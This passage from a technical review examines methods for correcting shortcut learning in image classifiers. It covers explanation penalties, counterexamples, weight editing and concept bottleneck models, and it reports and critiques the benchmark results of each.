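Here ℓ is the prediction loss for one image, $m_n$ is the mask over the corner square, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the gradient pixel by pixel. The last term, *weight decay*, is standard and keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ small and its output smooth. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) calls the gradient a first-order description of the model near one input, so the penalty directly controls only the effect of slight changes to the square.

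A *reward* uses the opposite kind of mark. The reviewer outlines the digit, and training pulls the attribution map towards that outline:

$$L_{\text{exp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\big\|\text{norm}\big(\text{map}_\theta(x_n)\big)-r_n\big\|_2^2$$

The mask $r_n$ is 1 on the digit and 0 elsewhere. Attribution on the square adds little to the loss, because the square is only 16 of the 784 pixels compared.

*Counterexamples*, the copies with a scrambled square and an unchanged label, keep the explanation out of the training objective.

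### Six methods on three datasets

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods that use these strategies. Four are penalties, each based on a different explainer. RRR is the gradient penalty. RRR-G uses GradCAM, a coarse map computed from a network's last convolutional layer. RBR uses influence functions, which trace how changes to a training example would change the model. CDEP splits the output into the part due to the marked region and the part due to everything else. The other two methods are HINT, a reward based on GradCAM, and CE, which adds counterexamples.

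The experiments used the digits with corner squares, pictures of clothing with the same squares, and ISIC19, which contains about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions. Some of the benign lesions in ISIC19 have a coloured patch beside them, which a network can use as a sign that the lesion is harmless. The squares in the test images had random shades, and the main test on ISIC19 left out images with patches. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

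| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| CE | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

On the digits, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 78.9 to 98.8 percent, matching a network that never sees a square. This is evidence about the network's behaviour, because a network that still relied on the squares would lose accuracy when their shades were random.

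RRR-G and CDEP recovered only 60 to 66 percent of the lost accuracy on clothing, and HINT recovered none. Friedrich and colleagues are therefore generous when they write that every method except HINT also recovers the accuracy on clothing.

On the skin images, no method improved accuracy. A supplementary test, which used the same malignant images as the main test but benign images with patches, helps explain why. The uncorrected network scored 93.0 percent on this test and 88.4 percent on the main test, which had no patches, a gap of 4.6 points. Friedrich and colleagues take the higher scores with patches as a sign that the networks still use them to some extent. The gap is an imperfect measure, since lesions photographed with a patch may be easier to classify for other reasons. But a successful correction should have narrowed it, and it widened under four of the six methods, including the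 gradient penalty, where it grew to 6.1 points.

### What a lower attribution score shows

Friedrich and colleagues also introduced a *wrong-reason score*. They scale the positive values of an attribution map to between 0 and 1, count a pixel as active if its value exceeds a threshold, and report the share of the marked region that is active. A score of 0 means that the map highlights none of the square. (Their paper abbreviates input gradients as IG, which usually stands for integrated gradients.)

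| Network | Input gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Digits, RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Digits, RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Digits, CE | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |
| Skin, no correction | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Skin, RRR | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Skin, RRR-G | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |

On the digits, each penalty worked best when measured with the explainer used in training. RRR removed all attribution to the square as measured by input gradients, but LIME still marked 32.1 percent of it. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer.

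Most of the remaining 32.1 percent is probably a property of LIME rather than a sign that the network still uses the square. Every method except HINT brought the LIME score on digits to between 32 and 38 percent, including counterexamples, which put no explainer in the training objective. All these networks classified digits with random squares within two points of the clean network's accuracy. The LIME score of a network that never saw squares would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include that score.

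HINT shows the opposite mismatch. It raised accuracy on digits to 96.6 percent, but the GradCAM score for the square also rose, from 38.7 to 46.8, so anyone judging by the map would have concluded that the correction had made the model worse.

The results on the skin images are worrying. RRR-G cut the GradCAM score from 35.2 to 0.9, so the patch almost disappeared from the map. But accuracy stayed at 88.4 percent, and the gap between the tests with and without patches only shrank from 4.6 to 3.9 points. The training objective explicitly rewarded a lower score, so getting one shows that the optimiser worked, but not that the network stopped using the patch. Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless treat the lower scores on this dataset as proof that the methods are useful even when accuracy doesn't change.

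They openly state that their reading assumes the explainers are correct. Their own maps give reason to doubt this. Different explainers sometimes gave opposite pictures of the same network, and the GradCAM map shown for the uncorrected digit network doesn't highlight the corner, even though the accuracy figures clearly show that the network used it.

### Arbitrary, incomplete and late feedback

If a correction works because of what the person marked, marking something irrelevant should have no effect. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by marking a small rectangle at the edge of the image that touched neither the digit nor the square. They also tried marking only half of the square. The table shows the change in accuracy on digits, in percentage points.

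| Feedback | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary region | +3.3 | −4.2 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +4.1 | +0.3 |
| Half of the square | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +17.7 | +6.7 |
| Correct | +19.9 | +18.5 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +20.0 |

CDEP fails this test because it improved accuracy almost as much with meaningless feedback as with correct feedback, so the improvement can't have come from the reviewer's knowledge. It gained only 3.5 points with an empty mask, which suggests that penalising nearly any region discourages the network from using the square. With RBR, arbitrary feedback instead made some training runs collapse.

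Marking half of the square was nearly enough for the gradient penalty but not for counterexamples, because the untouched half still indicates the digit in every copy. The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen marked images, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

The results described so far come from corrections applied from the start of training. The "Switch XIL on" test applies them only after 50 epochs. Four of the six methods then recovered the lost accuracy, but CDEP and RBR did not. With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell sharply before climbing again, which the researchers attributed to poor tuning.

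This is good evidence that training can undo a shortcut the network has already learned, because the experiment measures behaviour and starts from a corrupted network. But the network had only two convolutional layers, and the experimenters knew exactly what was wrong with it. They also chose each method's weight λ by accuracy on images with random squares. The best values for digits ranged from 1 for RRR-G to 1,000,000 for CDEP. Someone with a real dataset can't tune λ this way without already having test images that lack the shortcut.

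### The dark corners

After training a network to ignore the coloured patches on the skin images, Friedrich and colleagues looked at its maps again and noticed that they highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which nobody had listed as a shortcut.

They present this as a strength of the method, since correcting one flaw exposed another. That is partly fair, and a reviewer who keeps looking might well remove both. But the network may also have begun to rely more on the corners because the penalty discouraged it from using the patches. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work showing that when a model has several shortcuts, suppressing some can increase its use of the others. A map made after the correction can't show whether the network's reliance on the corners grew or was already that strong. To find out, one would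 have to darken the corners of test images and compare the effect on the network before and after the correction.

The corners also make the accuracy test less reliable. The researchers had removed patches from the main skin test but not shortcuts they didn't know about, so a network could keep its score by relying on corners instead of patches. They left the skin images out of their further evaluations for this reason.

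### Using several explainers at once

If a correction fits itself to one explainer, an obvious remedy is to use several. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tried this by adding one explanation loss per explainer, each with its own weight:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\sum_i \lambda_i L_i$$

Combining RRR, RRR-G and RBR on digits gave wrong-reason scores of 0.0 for both input gradients and integrated gradients, 3.5 for GradCAM and 27.9 for LIME. The gradient penalty alone gave 13.3 for GradCAM and 32.1 for LIME, so the combination produced better maps. Accuracy was 98.3 percent with the combination and 98.8 percent with the gradient penalty alone.

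These figures can't show whether several explainers correct behaviour better than one, because the single methods had already raised accuracy on the digits to the clean network's level. On clothing there was room for improvement, but the three-way combination reached 88.4 percent, less than the 89.4 percent reached with the gradient penalty alone. The experiment measured only explanations and accuracy. It might be harder for a network to fool three explainers than one, but testing that would require a shortcut that survives correction with one explainer.

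### When the map improves more than the behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, separated explanations from behaviour more thoroughly. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and asked networks to name the garment. The outline of the garment served as the rationale. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner,
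- a type of background, such as ships, that tends to go with one garment,
- a colour cast over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images. With ten garments, a 10 percent match is chance, and the researchers used that setting to test whether a network could classify garments without the shortcut. They trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs.

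They compared four training objectives, two of which change the images while the other two constrain the attribution map.

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The garment alone on a plain background, with its usual label |
| Uncertainty | The image with the garment covered, for which the network should give all ten answers equal probability |
| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the garment |
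| Alignment | A reward for a map that resembles the garment's outline |

The researchers then took four measurements. *Robustness* is accuracy when the shortcut is random. They measured reliance by showing the network the garment alone and the shortcut alone, and subtracting one accuracy from the other:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{garment only}}-A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A network with a negative Φ does better from the shortcut than from the garment. *Plausibility* is mainly the share of the map's total attribution that falls on the garment. For faithfulness, which they call fidelity, they replaced pixels step by step, once starting with those the map ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. If the map is faithful, replacing the highest-ranked pixels should change the prediction much sooner. Their score is

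$$\text{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

where $L_i$ is 1 if the original prediction survives *i* steps of replacing low-ranked pixels and 0 if it doesn't, and $M_i$ is the same for high-ranked pixels. The cubic factor gives the early steps most of the weight.

Invariance and Alignment, which constrain the map, raised its plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy under random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on cut-out garments raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points and improved plausibility only modestly. It also produced the clearest shift in reliance from the shortcut to the garment, especially for the corner square and for backgrounds strongly linked to a garment.

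Even these gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights for each objective and reported the one with the best accuracy under random shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't choose the weight this way. The comparison between objectives still holds, since they all had the same advantage.

How much the maps improved also depended on the explainer, much as in the earlier experiments. Training used plain gradients as the explainer, and the improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients but much less to LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image.

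Faithfulness did not consistently improve with plausibility or robustness. In one experiment, the corner square matched the garment in 95 percent of training images, and the researchers trained a ResNet18 with all four objectives combined. The network became more accurate when the squares were random, relied more on the garment and produced maps that highlighted the garment, but the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the maps towards the garment more than it had shifted the network, so the maps no longer showed the network's remaining sensitivity to the square. The uncorrected network's maps could be very faithful because they highlighted the square. A reviewer comparing the two sets of maps would rightly prefer the corrected network but would overestimate how thoroughly the correction had worked.

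The study used artificial images and only plain gradients as the training signal. Its main limitation here is that it guided networks during training and never revised a finished model that had learned the shortcut. Revision could be harder because the model would have to unlearn the shortcut, and the experiment that switched correction on late covered only small networks.

The distinction between maps and behaviour also matters for newer work. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on records of where people look in pictures. The model's attention came to match human gaze better than that of a control model trained on the same records paired with the wrong images, so the improvement came from the content of the human data. But the improvement was largest on pictures where the human observers disagreed with one another, which left the least agreed standard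 to match. And agreement between a map and human gaze is plausibility, which in the clothing experiments was weak evidence of reliance.

### Why a colour cast is hard to correct

None of the four objectives dealt well with the colour cast, because an outline only separates the object from its background, and the cast covers both. Suppose that shirts usually come with a red cast. Cutting out the shirt removes the red background, but the shirt itself is still red, so training on the cut-out still rewards the network for answering "shirt" in response to red.

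Constraining the map has the same limitation. A network can detect the colour cast from the shirt's own pixels. All its attribution then falls inside the outline, and the Invariance penalty is zero. The reviewer wants the network to use the shape of these pixels and ignore their colour, but a mask can only mark pixels as relevant or irrelevant. In the experiment, Invariance and Alignment came closer to Sufficiency on colour than on the other shortcuts, but their gains were small and inconsistent.

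A developer who knew about the colour cast could recolour copies of the images at random. These copies would be counterexamples of the usual kind, and making them would not require an outline. But the developer has to name the property, and neither the map nor the mask contains it. Medical images raise the same problem when each hospital's scanner gives its pictures a slightly different tint.

### Penalising a whole region

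The gradient penalty acts only at the training images, and a network can have zero slope there while depending heavily on the shortcut, as the worked example with two inputs showed. Ghitu and colleagues address this directly. Their method, R4, penalises the steepest gradient anywhere in a region around each image:

$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m_n\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x_n+m_n\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

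The change ξ affects only the marked pixels, and ε limits its size. If the gradient stays below δ throughout the region, changing the marked pixels by up to ε can change the output by at most δε. (The paper states a slightly weaker bound.) This is a guarantee, but it covers only one image, its marked pixels and changes no larger than ε.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so Ghitu and colleagues try three approximations. The first samples random changes and keeps the worst, and the second searches for a bad change step by step, but both can miss the true maximum. The third, Cert-R4, feeds ranges of pixel values through the network and obtains a range certain to contain every possible gradient, so only it can support the guarantee.

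They report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group of test images where the network is least accurate. For the skin images, for example, the groups are benign lesions with patches, benign lesions without patches, and malignant lesions.

| Training | Digits | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Best earlier method | 88.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
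| R4, random changes | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| R4, step-by-step search | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The improvement on digits is clear. On the skin images, Cert-R4 beat the best earlier method by 0.6 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs. The random version did better there but was very unstable on the plants.

Ghitu and colleagues also measured reliance more directly, by comparing a network's sensitivity to disturbances in regions of ordinary photographs that people had marked as relevant or irrelevant. The relative sensitivity score for the relevant regions rose from 48.5 without correction to 51.6 with the gradient penalty and 68.5 with the step-by-step version of R4. Accuracy was 99.1 percent both without correction and with that version of R4, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

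Cert-R4's certificates don't prove that the marked pixels have no effect. The average certified range of the gradients on those pixels was 0.93 for digits and 89 for plants, which is far smaller than an uncorrected network's but still too wide. A narrow range isn't enough either. The plain gradient penalty had a much narrower one on the skin images, apparently because that network had become insensitive to everything, including the lesion.

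A result in the appendix by Ghitu and colleagues casts doubt on earlier successes. When they reduced the share of training images with masks but left weight decay at its usual strength, the accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed. They suspect that in many earlier experiments weight decay produced most of the improvement, or was at least necessary for it. This fits the toy experiment by Heo and colleagues, in which the gradient penalty worked only together with strong weight decay. If so, some networks stopped using a shortcut because they had become smoother in general, and the person's marks contributed less than they appeared to. Cert-R4 used no weight decay to get its results with varying shares of masks.

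Errors in the masks did the most harm when the mask was too large, because the penalty also suppressed relevant features. Masks that were too small did little harm, which agrees with the finding that masking half a square is nearly enough.

### Teaching the right reason

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue against penalising wrong reasons, because there are too many to list. Their method rewards the right reason and doesn't use attribution maps. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the network trains on labels as usual. In the other, it processes the full image and a copy that shows only the relevant region, and an added layer learns to make the internal features of the full image resemble those of the copy. Separating the steps prevents the two goals from pulling the same weights in opposite directions.

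They trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. They then removed the bodies and tested the networks on bare triangles and circles. This is a good test of success because a network that had learned the rule about heads should still classify these correctly.

| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
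|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| 100 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 81.3 |
| 500 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |

These are accuracies in percent for balanced training sets. The gradient penalty beat labels alone by about three points at two of the four sizes and did worse at the other two. Its gain on the digits was 20 points, but the tasks differ. The digit networks had 60,000 images and one small cue to avoid, whereas the fox networks had few images and no planted cue. The fox networks had to find the right rule in the first place, and a penalty helps little with that.

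When the researchers did plant a shortcut, their method also had the highest accuracy on clean test images. But they concede that it can't force a network to use *only* the right reason, and the results support this. Although a child could do the task perfectly, the network still got about one bare shape in twelve wrong with 1,000 images.

### Editing a finished network

Most of these methods train a network from scratch. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a few weights in a trained one. The method starts with an image that contains a shortcut and a copy without it. For example, the image might show a skin lesion with a coloured patch, and the copy would have the patch replaced by skin from elsewhere in the picture. The change in weights is meant to make the network process the original image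 as it already processes the copy.

They treat a layer's weights *W* as a memory that turns an input, the key *k*, into an output, the value *v* = *Wk*. The edit has the form

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

where $k^*$ is the key from the image with the patch, *C* summarises the keys the layer has met before, and Λ is chosen so that $k^*$ now produces the value from the clean copy. The factor $C^{-1}$ limits the disturbance to other keys. To decide which layer to edit, the program computes integrated gradients along the path from one image to the other and finds the layer where an edit should help most. It then repeats the process until the two predictions are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

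The attribution method chooses the layer but doesn't judge the result. For that, Yang and colleagues compare accuracy on images with and without the shortcut, which is a measure of reliance. They got these results on the skin images:

| Network | Cleaned images used | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | – | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
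| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| Edited in the last layer | 10 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Edited in chosen layers | 10 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

This is the most encouraging evidence for revising finished models. Ten cleaned images nearly closed the gap, and overall accuracy rose from 79 to 80 percent. The exact size of the final gap is uncertain, though. Every accuracy in the comparison is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with 200 images in each set. If so, the final gap of 1.5 points is a difference of only three images.

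The method also worked on planted triggers, small patterns that make a network give the answer an attacker chose. After an edit based on one image with the trigger at the bottom right, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to 6 percent at that position and 9 percent at three positions the edit had not used.

A correction can narrow the gap by making the network fail on images both with and without the shortcut. Yang and colleagues also tested P-ClArC, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes as an extra layer that removes the shortcut's direction from a finished network's activations. On a set of small photographs, P-ClArC cut the gap to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the clean images of the affected class fell from 94 to 17 percent.

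The skin results also show that removing a wrong reason from a network does not teach it the right one. The network correctly classified 87.5 percent of the lesions with patches before the edit, but only 62.5 percent afterwards. It had never learned to recognise benign lesions very well, and the patches had hidden this.

Someone also has to find the patches and clean the images. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) proposes to automate part of this work. A person describes what should matter for each class, and a vision-language model compares that description with the explanations of individual predictions to produce the corrections. To save effort, the program checks only the training images on which the model is most certain, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and lead to confident answers. It would therefore miss a shortcut that changes the prediction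 only when the model is uncertain.

*S²COPE* (2026) discovers the concepts itself. On nearly 30,000 skin images, it produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without being told about the patches. The researchers used these descriptions to filter out images with patches, catching 83.4 percent of them, and retrained the final classifier on the rest. To measure how much the classifier relied on the patches, they pasted one onto images of malignant lesions that it had recognised correctly. The patch caused an error in 74.9 percent of cases before the correction and still did in 59.9 percent afterwards.

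## Experiments on models whose concepts can be read and edited

A network's attribution map can improve while the network keeps using a shortcut, because the map is computed separately from the decision. Some researchers therefore build models that must compute their decisions from concepts a person can read. The person can then inspect those concepts directly and change one to see whether the answer changes.

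### Correcting one concept

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder gives each named concept a value, and a final layer computes the answer from those values. If the encoder in a model that identifies bird species reports black wings on a white-winged bird, a person can overwrite that value and the final layer will recompute the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that people can also set concept values to supply what they already know. For example, a radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

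Overwriting a value corrects one answer but doesn't change the model, so the encoder can make the same mistake on the next white-winged bird. Overwriting is still a useful safeguard when an expert checks every case.

Developers can train the two parts separately, so that the final layer learns from true concept labels, or train them together. Joint training minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x),c\big)+L_{\text{answer}}\big(f(g(x)),y\big)$$

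where *g* is the encoder, *f* is the final layer, *c* and *y* are the correct concepts and answer, and λ sets how much the concepts count. A *hard* model passes only yes or no for each concept. A *soft* model passes a number between 0 and 1, and the final layer can use the exact number.

### Leakage

A soft model can hide information in those numbers. Suppose a model has to recognise the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and one of its concepts is "closed loop". The encoder outputs 0.9 for every 6, 0.7 for every 0, and 0.1 for every 1 and 7. If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the concept is perfectly accurate. But the final layer can also use the exact value to tell a 6 from a 0, even though both have a loop. If a reviewer sees a 0, correctly confirms that it has a loop and raises the value from 0.7 to 1, the final layer will wrongly call it a 6.

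This is called concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, *I*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

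$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the model's value for the concept, $c_i$ is the true value, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the four digits are equally common, the uncertainty is 2 bits. The true yes-or-no value for "closed loop" removes 1 bit. The leaky value removes 1.5 bits because it also separates 0 from 6, so the score is 0.25. A second score measures extra information about other concepts in the same way.

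Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy to show that accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. They then replaced every concept value with the true one. The last column gives the shortfall, or how far the model's accuracy after this replacement fell below that of a final layer trained on true concepts.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
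|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | unbounded values, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | unbounded values, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | unbounded values, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The concepts in the last row were already right, and the "correction" did little more than round each value to 0 or 1. Accuracy still fell from 100 percent to at most 33 percent, so the final layer must have been using the fractional values.

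These datasets are synthetic, but the leakage score also correlated with the shortfall on real photographs of birds (0.72) and skin lesions (0.49). Good results after correction don't rule out leakage, because Parisini and colleagues found that among models trained to cope with corrections, those with more leakage can respond better to them.

They trace leakage to four causes: too little weight on the concepts in training, concept values that can carry more information than a yes or no, a concept list that omits something the task needs, and a final layer that can't represent the true rule. Raising the weight on the concepts, λ, reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and very high values can prevent the model from learning the task. An omitted concept is the hardest cause to fix. In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour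 grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may store signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommended treatment for a reason unrelated to grade.

### Measurements on photographs

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of bottleneck model on three sets of photographs. One set, PartImageNet, has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model trained on the true yes-or-no concepts reached only about 12 percent accuracy. The hard models did about as well, at 9 to 10 percent. The standard soft model reached 71 percent, close to the 77 percent of an ordinary network, and its concept accuracy was 99 percent. Most of its correct answers must therefore depend on leaked information that the concept labels do not contain. A reviewer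 who read its concepts would find nearly all of them right but still not know why it chose most of its answers.

Alshami and colleagues also tested whether the models' concept predictions depend on the right evidence. On computer-generated pictures of birds with one attribute replaced, the models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 percent of the time, worse than chance. They detected that the old attribute was gone 50 to 61 percent of the time. On ordinary photographs of birds, five of the six models predicted concepts with 95 or 96 percent accuracy. The encoder probably identifies the species and predicts the attributes that usually go with it. Generated pictures may also cause errors for other reasons, but this experiment at least changes the attribute itself.

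Another test used attribution maps to check whether the evidence for each concept lay in the right part of the image. For birds, 26 to 40 percent of that evidence fell inside the marked region with GradCAM, but 53 to 68 percent did with a variant of GradCAM. The result evidently depends on the map as much as on the model, so it is weaker evidence than the replaced attributes.

The datasets limit what such studies can establish. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on bottleneck models and found that 72 used the same bird dataset. Each of the ten most common datasets had at least one serious problem, such as wrong, missing or subjective concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks with known rules. In one, the model checks whether a Sudoku board is valid by judging 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block.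 Even very accurate concept judgements can give unreliable answers here, because a valid board passes only if all 27 are right. If each judgement has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the model rejects about 24 percent of valid boards.

They also propose judging a bottleneck model by its *gain*, which is its accuracy after correction minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. Correction may improve a bottleneck model and still leave it less accurate than the ordinary network, whose concepts nobody can read.

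### An argument for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to trying to eliminate leakage because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model restricted to the listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate, and people will not use it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the extra information supplies what the listed concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. Corrections then work without destroying the extra information.

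To encourage this, the method adds a penalty for wrong answers when the true concepts replace the predicted ones:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{answer}}\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model on the bird photographs with only 22 named concepts, plus 500 unnamed values that could carry any information. It reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for a model with almost no leakage. Its concepts were about as accurate as that model's, and it responded better to corrections. Some leaky models trained without the penalty hardly responded to corrections at all.

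This refutes the claim that leakage always makes correction useless. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest final-layer weights for each species in both models. On average 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the model with little leakage. This comparison is less convincing because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The unnamed values evidently matter, since accuracy rose by about 26 points.

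A person who reads the 22 concepts doesn't know what the other 500 values contain, and one of them could be a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. This is a fair defence of leaky models, which may well be the best choice for many tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are based only on the listed concepts.

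### Debugging the concepts and their use

A bottleneck model can fail because a concept is bad or because the final layer combines good ones wrongly. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) suggests a procedure for locating the fault. The person debugging the model first checks whether it has enough good concepts to reach the right answer. If it does, they correct the weights that combine the concepts; otherwise, they correct the concepts themselves.

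Correcting the weights is harder when the concepts are still being learned. An instruction not to use concept 5 becomes wrong if further training turns concept 5 into something else. The model may also relearn a forbidden concept elsewhere. In an example from Bontempelli and colleagues, half the images of a class contain a green circle, the other half contain a pink triangle, and all happen to contain a yellow square. The model may learn two concepts for the class. If a person forbids the first because it detects the yellow square, the second can learn to detect the square instead. Bontempelli and colleagues propose a penalty designed to stay valid when the concepts change.

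### Neural Concept Binder

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, so some models discover concepts in unlabelled images, and people then check those concepts. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes such a model for images from Clevr, a dataset of simple computer-drawn objects.

It forms concepts in two stages. In the first, a network learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It assigns each object to a *slot* and divides the slot into *blocks*, which ideally hold separate properties such as colour and shape. In the second, a clustering program groups similar values within each block and stores typical examples of each group. A group is a concept, with a name such as H5 for group 5 in block H. When the model processes a new object, it compares each block with the stored examples and assigns the concept of the nearest one:

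$$c^j=v_{l^*},\qquad l^*=\arg\min_l\, d\big(\text{enc}^j_l,\,z^j\big)$$

where $z^j$ is the object's value in block *j*, $\text{enc}^j_l$ is a stored example, $v_l$ is its concept and *d* is distance. This replaces 2,048 continuous numbers with at most 16 symbols. The symbols keep most of the useful information. A simple classifier trained on 2,000 of them identified the objects' properties with 97.3 percent accuracy, against 98.9 percent from the continuous numbers. With only 20 training examples, the symbols did better, at 88.6 against 79.1 percent.

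A person can inspect the concepts in four ways:

- *Implicit* inspection shows examples of a concept.
- *Comparative* inspection shows examples of two concepts side by side, to explain why an object is H5 and not H1.
- *Interventional* inspection replaces one block of an object with a block from another concept and draws the resulting picture.
- *Similarity* inspection shows which concepts lie close together in the model's continuous values.

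The third is the most informative because the picture shows the effect of changing the concept. If only the shape changes, the block probably stands for shape.

A person revises the model's concepts by editing its stored examples. If two groups both stand for purple, the person can merge them by giving them the same symbol. They can also delete a misplaced example or a whole group, or add examples that define a new concept. None of these edits requires retraining the network. But if the network itself has mixed up colour and shape, the person has to train it further.

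### Editing concepts to solve Sudokus

The researchers tested the edits on Sudokus in which pictures replace the digits, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. The program receives 1, 3, 5 or 10 example pictures for each digit, learns which concepts go with which digit and passes the result to an ordinary Sudoku solver. In the main test, 51 of the 81 cells contain pictures, and one misread picture can make the puzzle unsolvable. The easier version varies only shape and colour, while the harder one also varies size and material. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

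| Version | Concepts | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Unrevised | 6.1 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Easier | Revised by GPT-4 | 34.6 | 48.3 | 54.3 | 61.8 |
| Easier | Revised by simulated human | 54.4 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| Harder | Unrevised | 0.0 | 12.4 | 26.6 | 38.2 |
| Harder | Revised by GPT-4 | 1.1 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Harder | Revised by simulated human | 3.2 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 49.0 |

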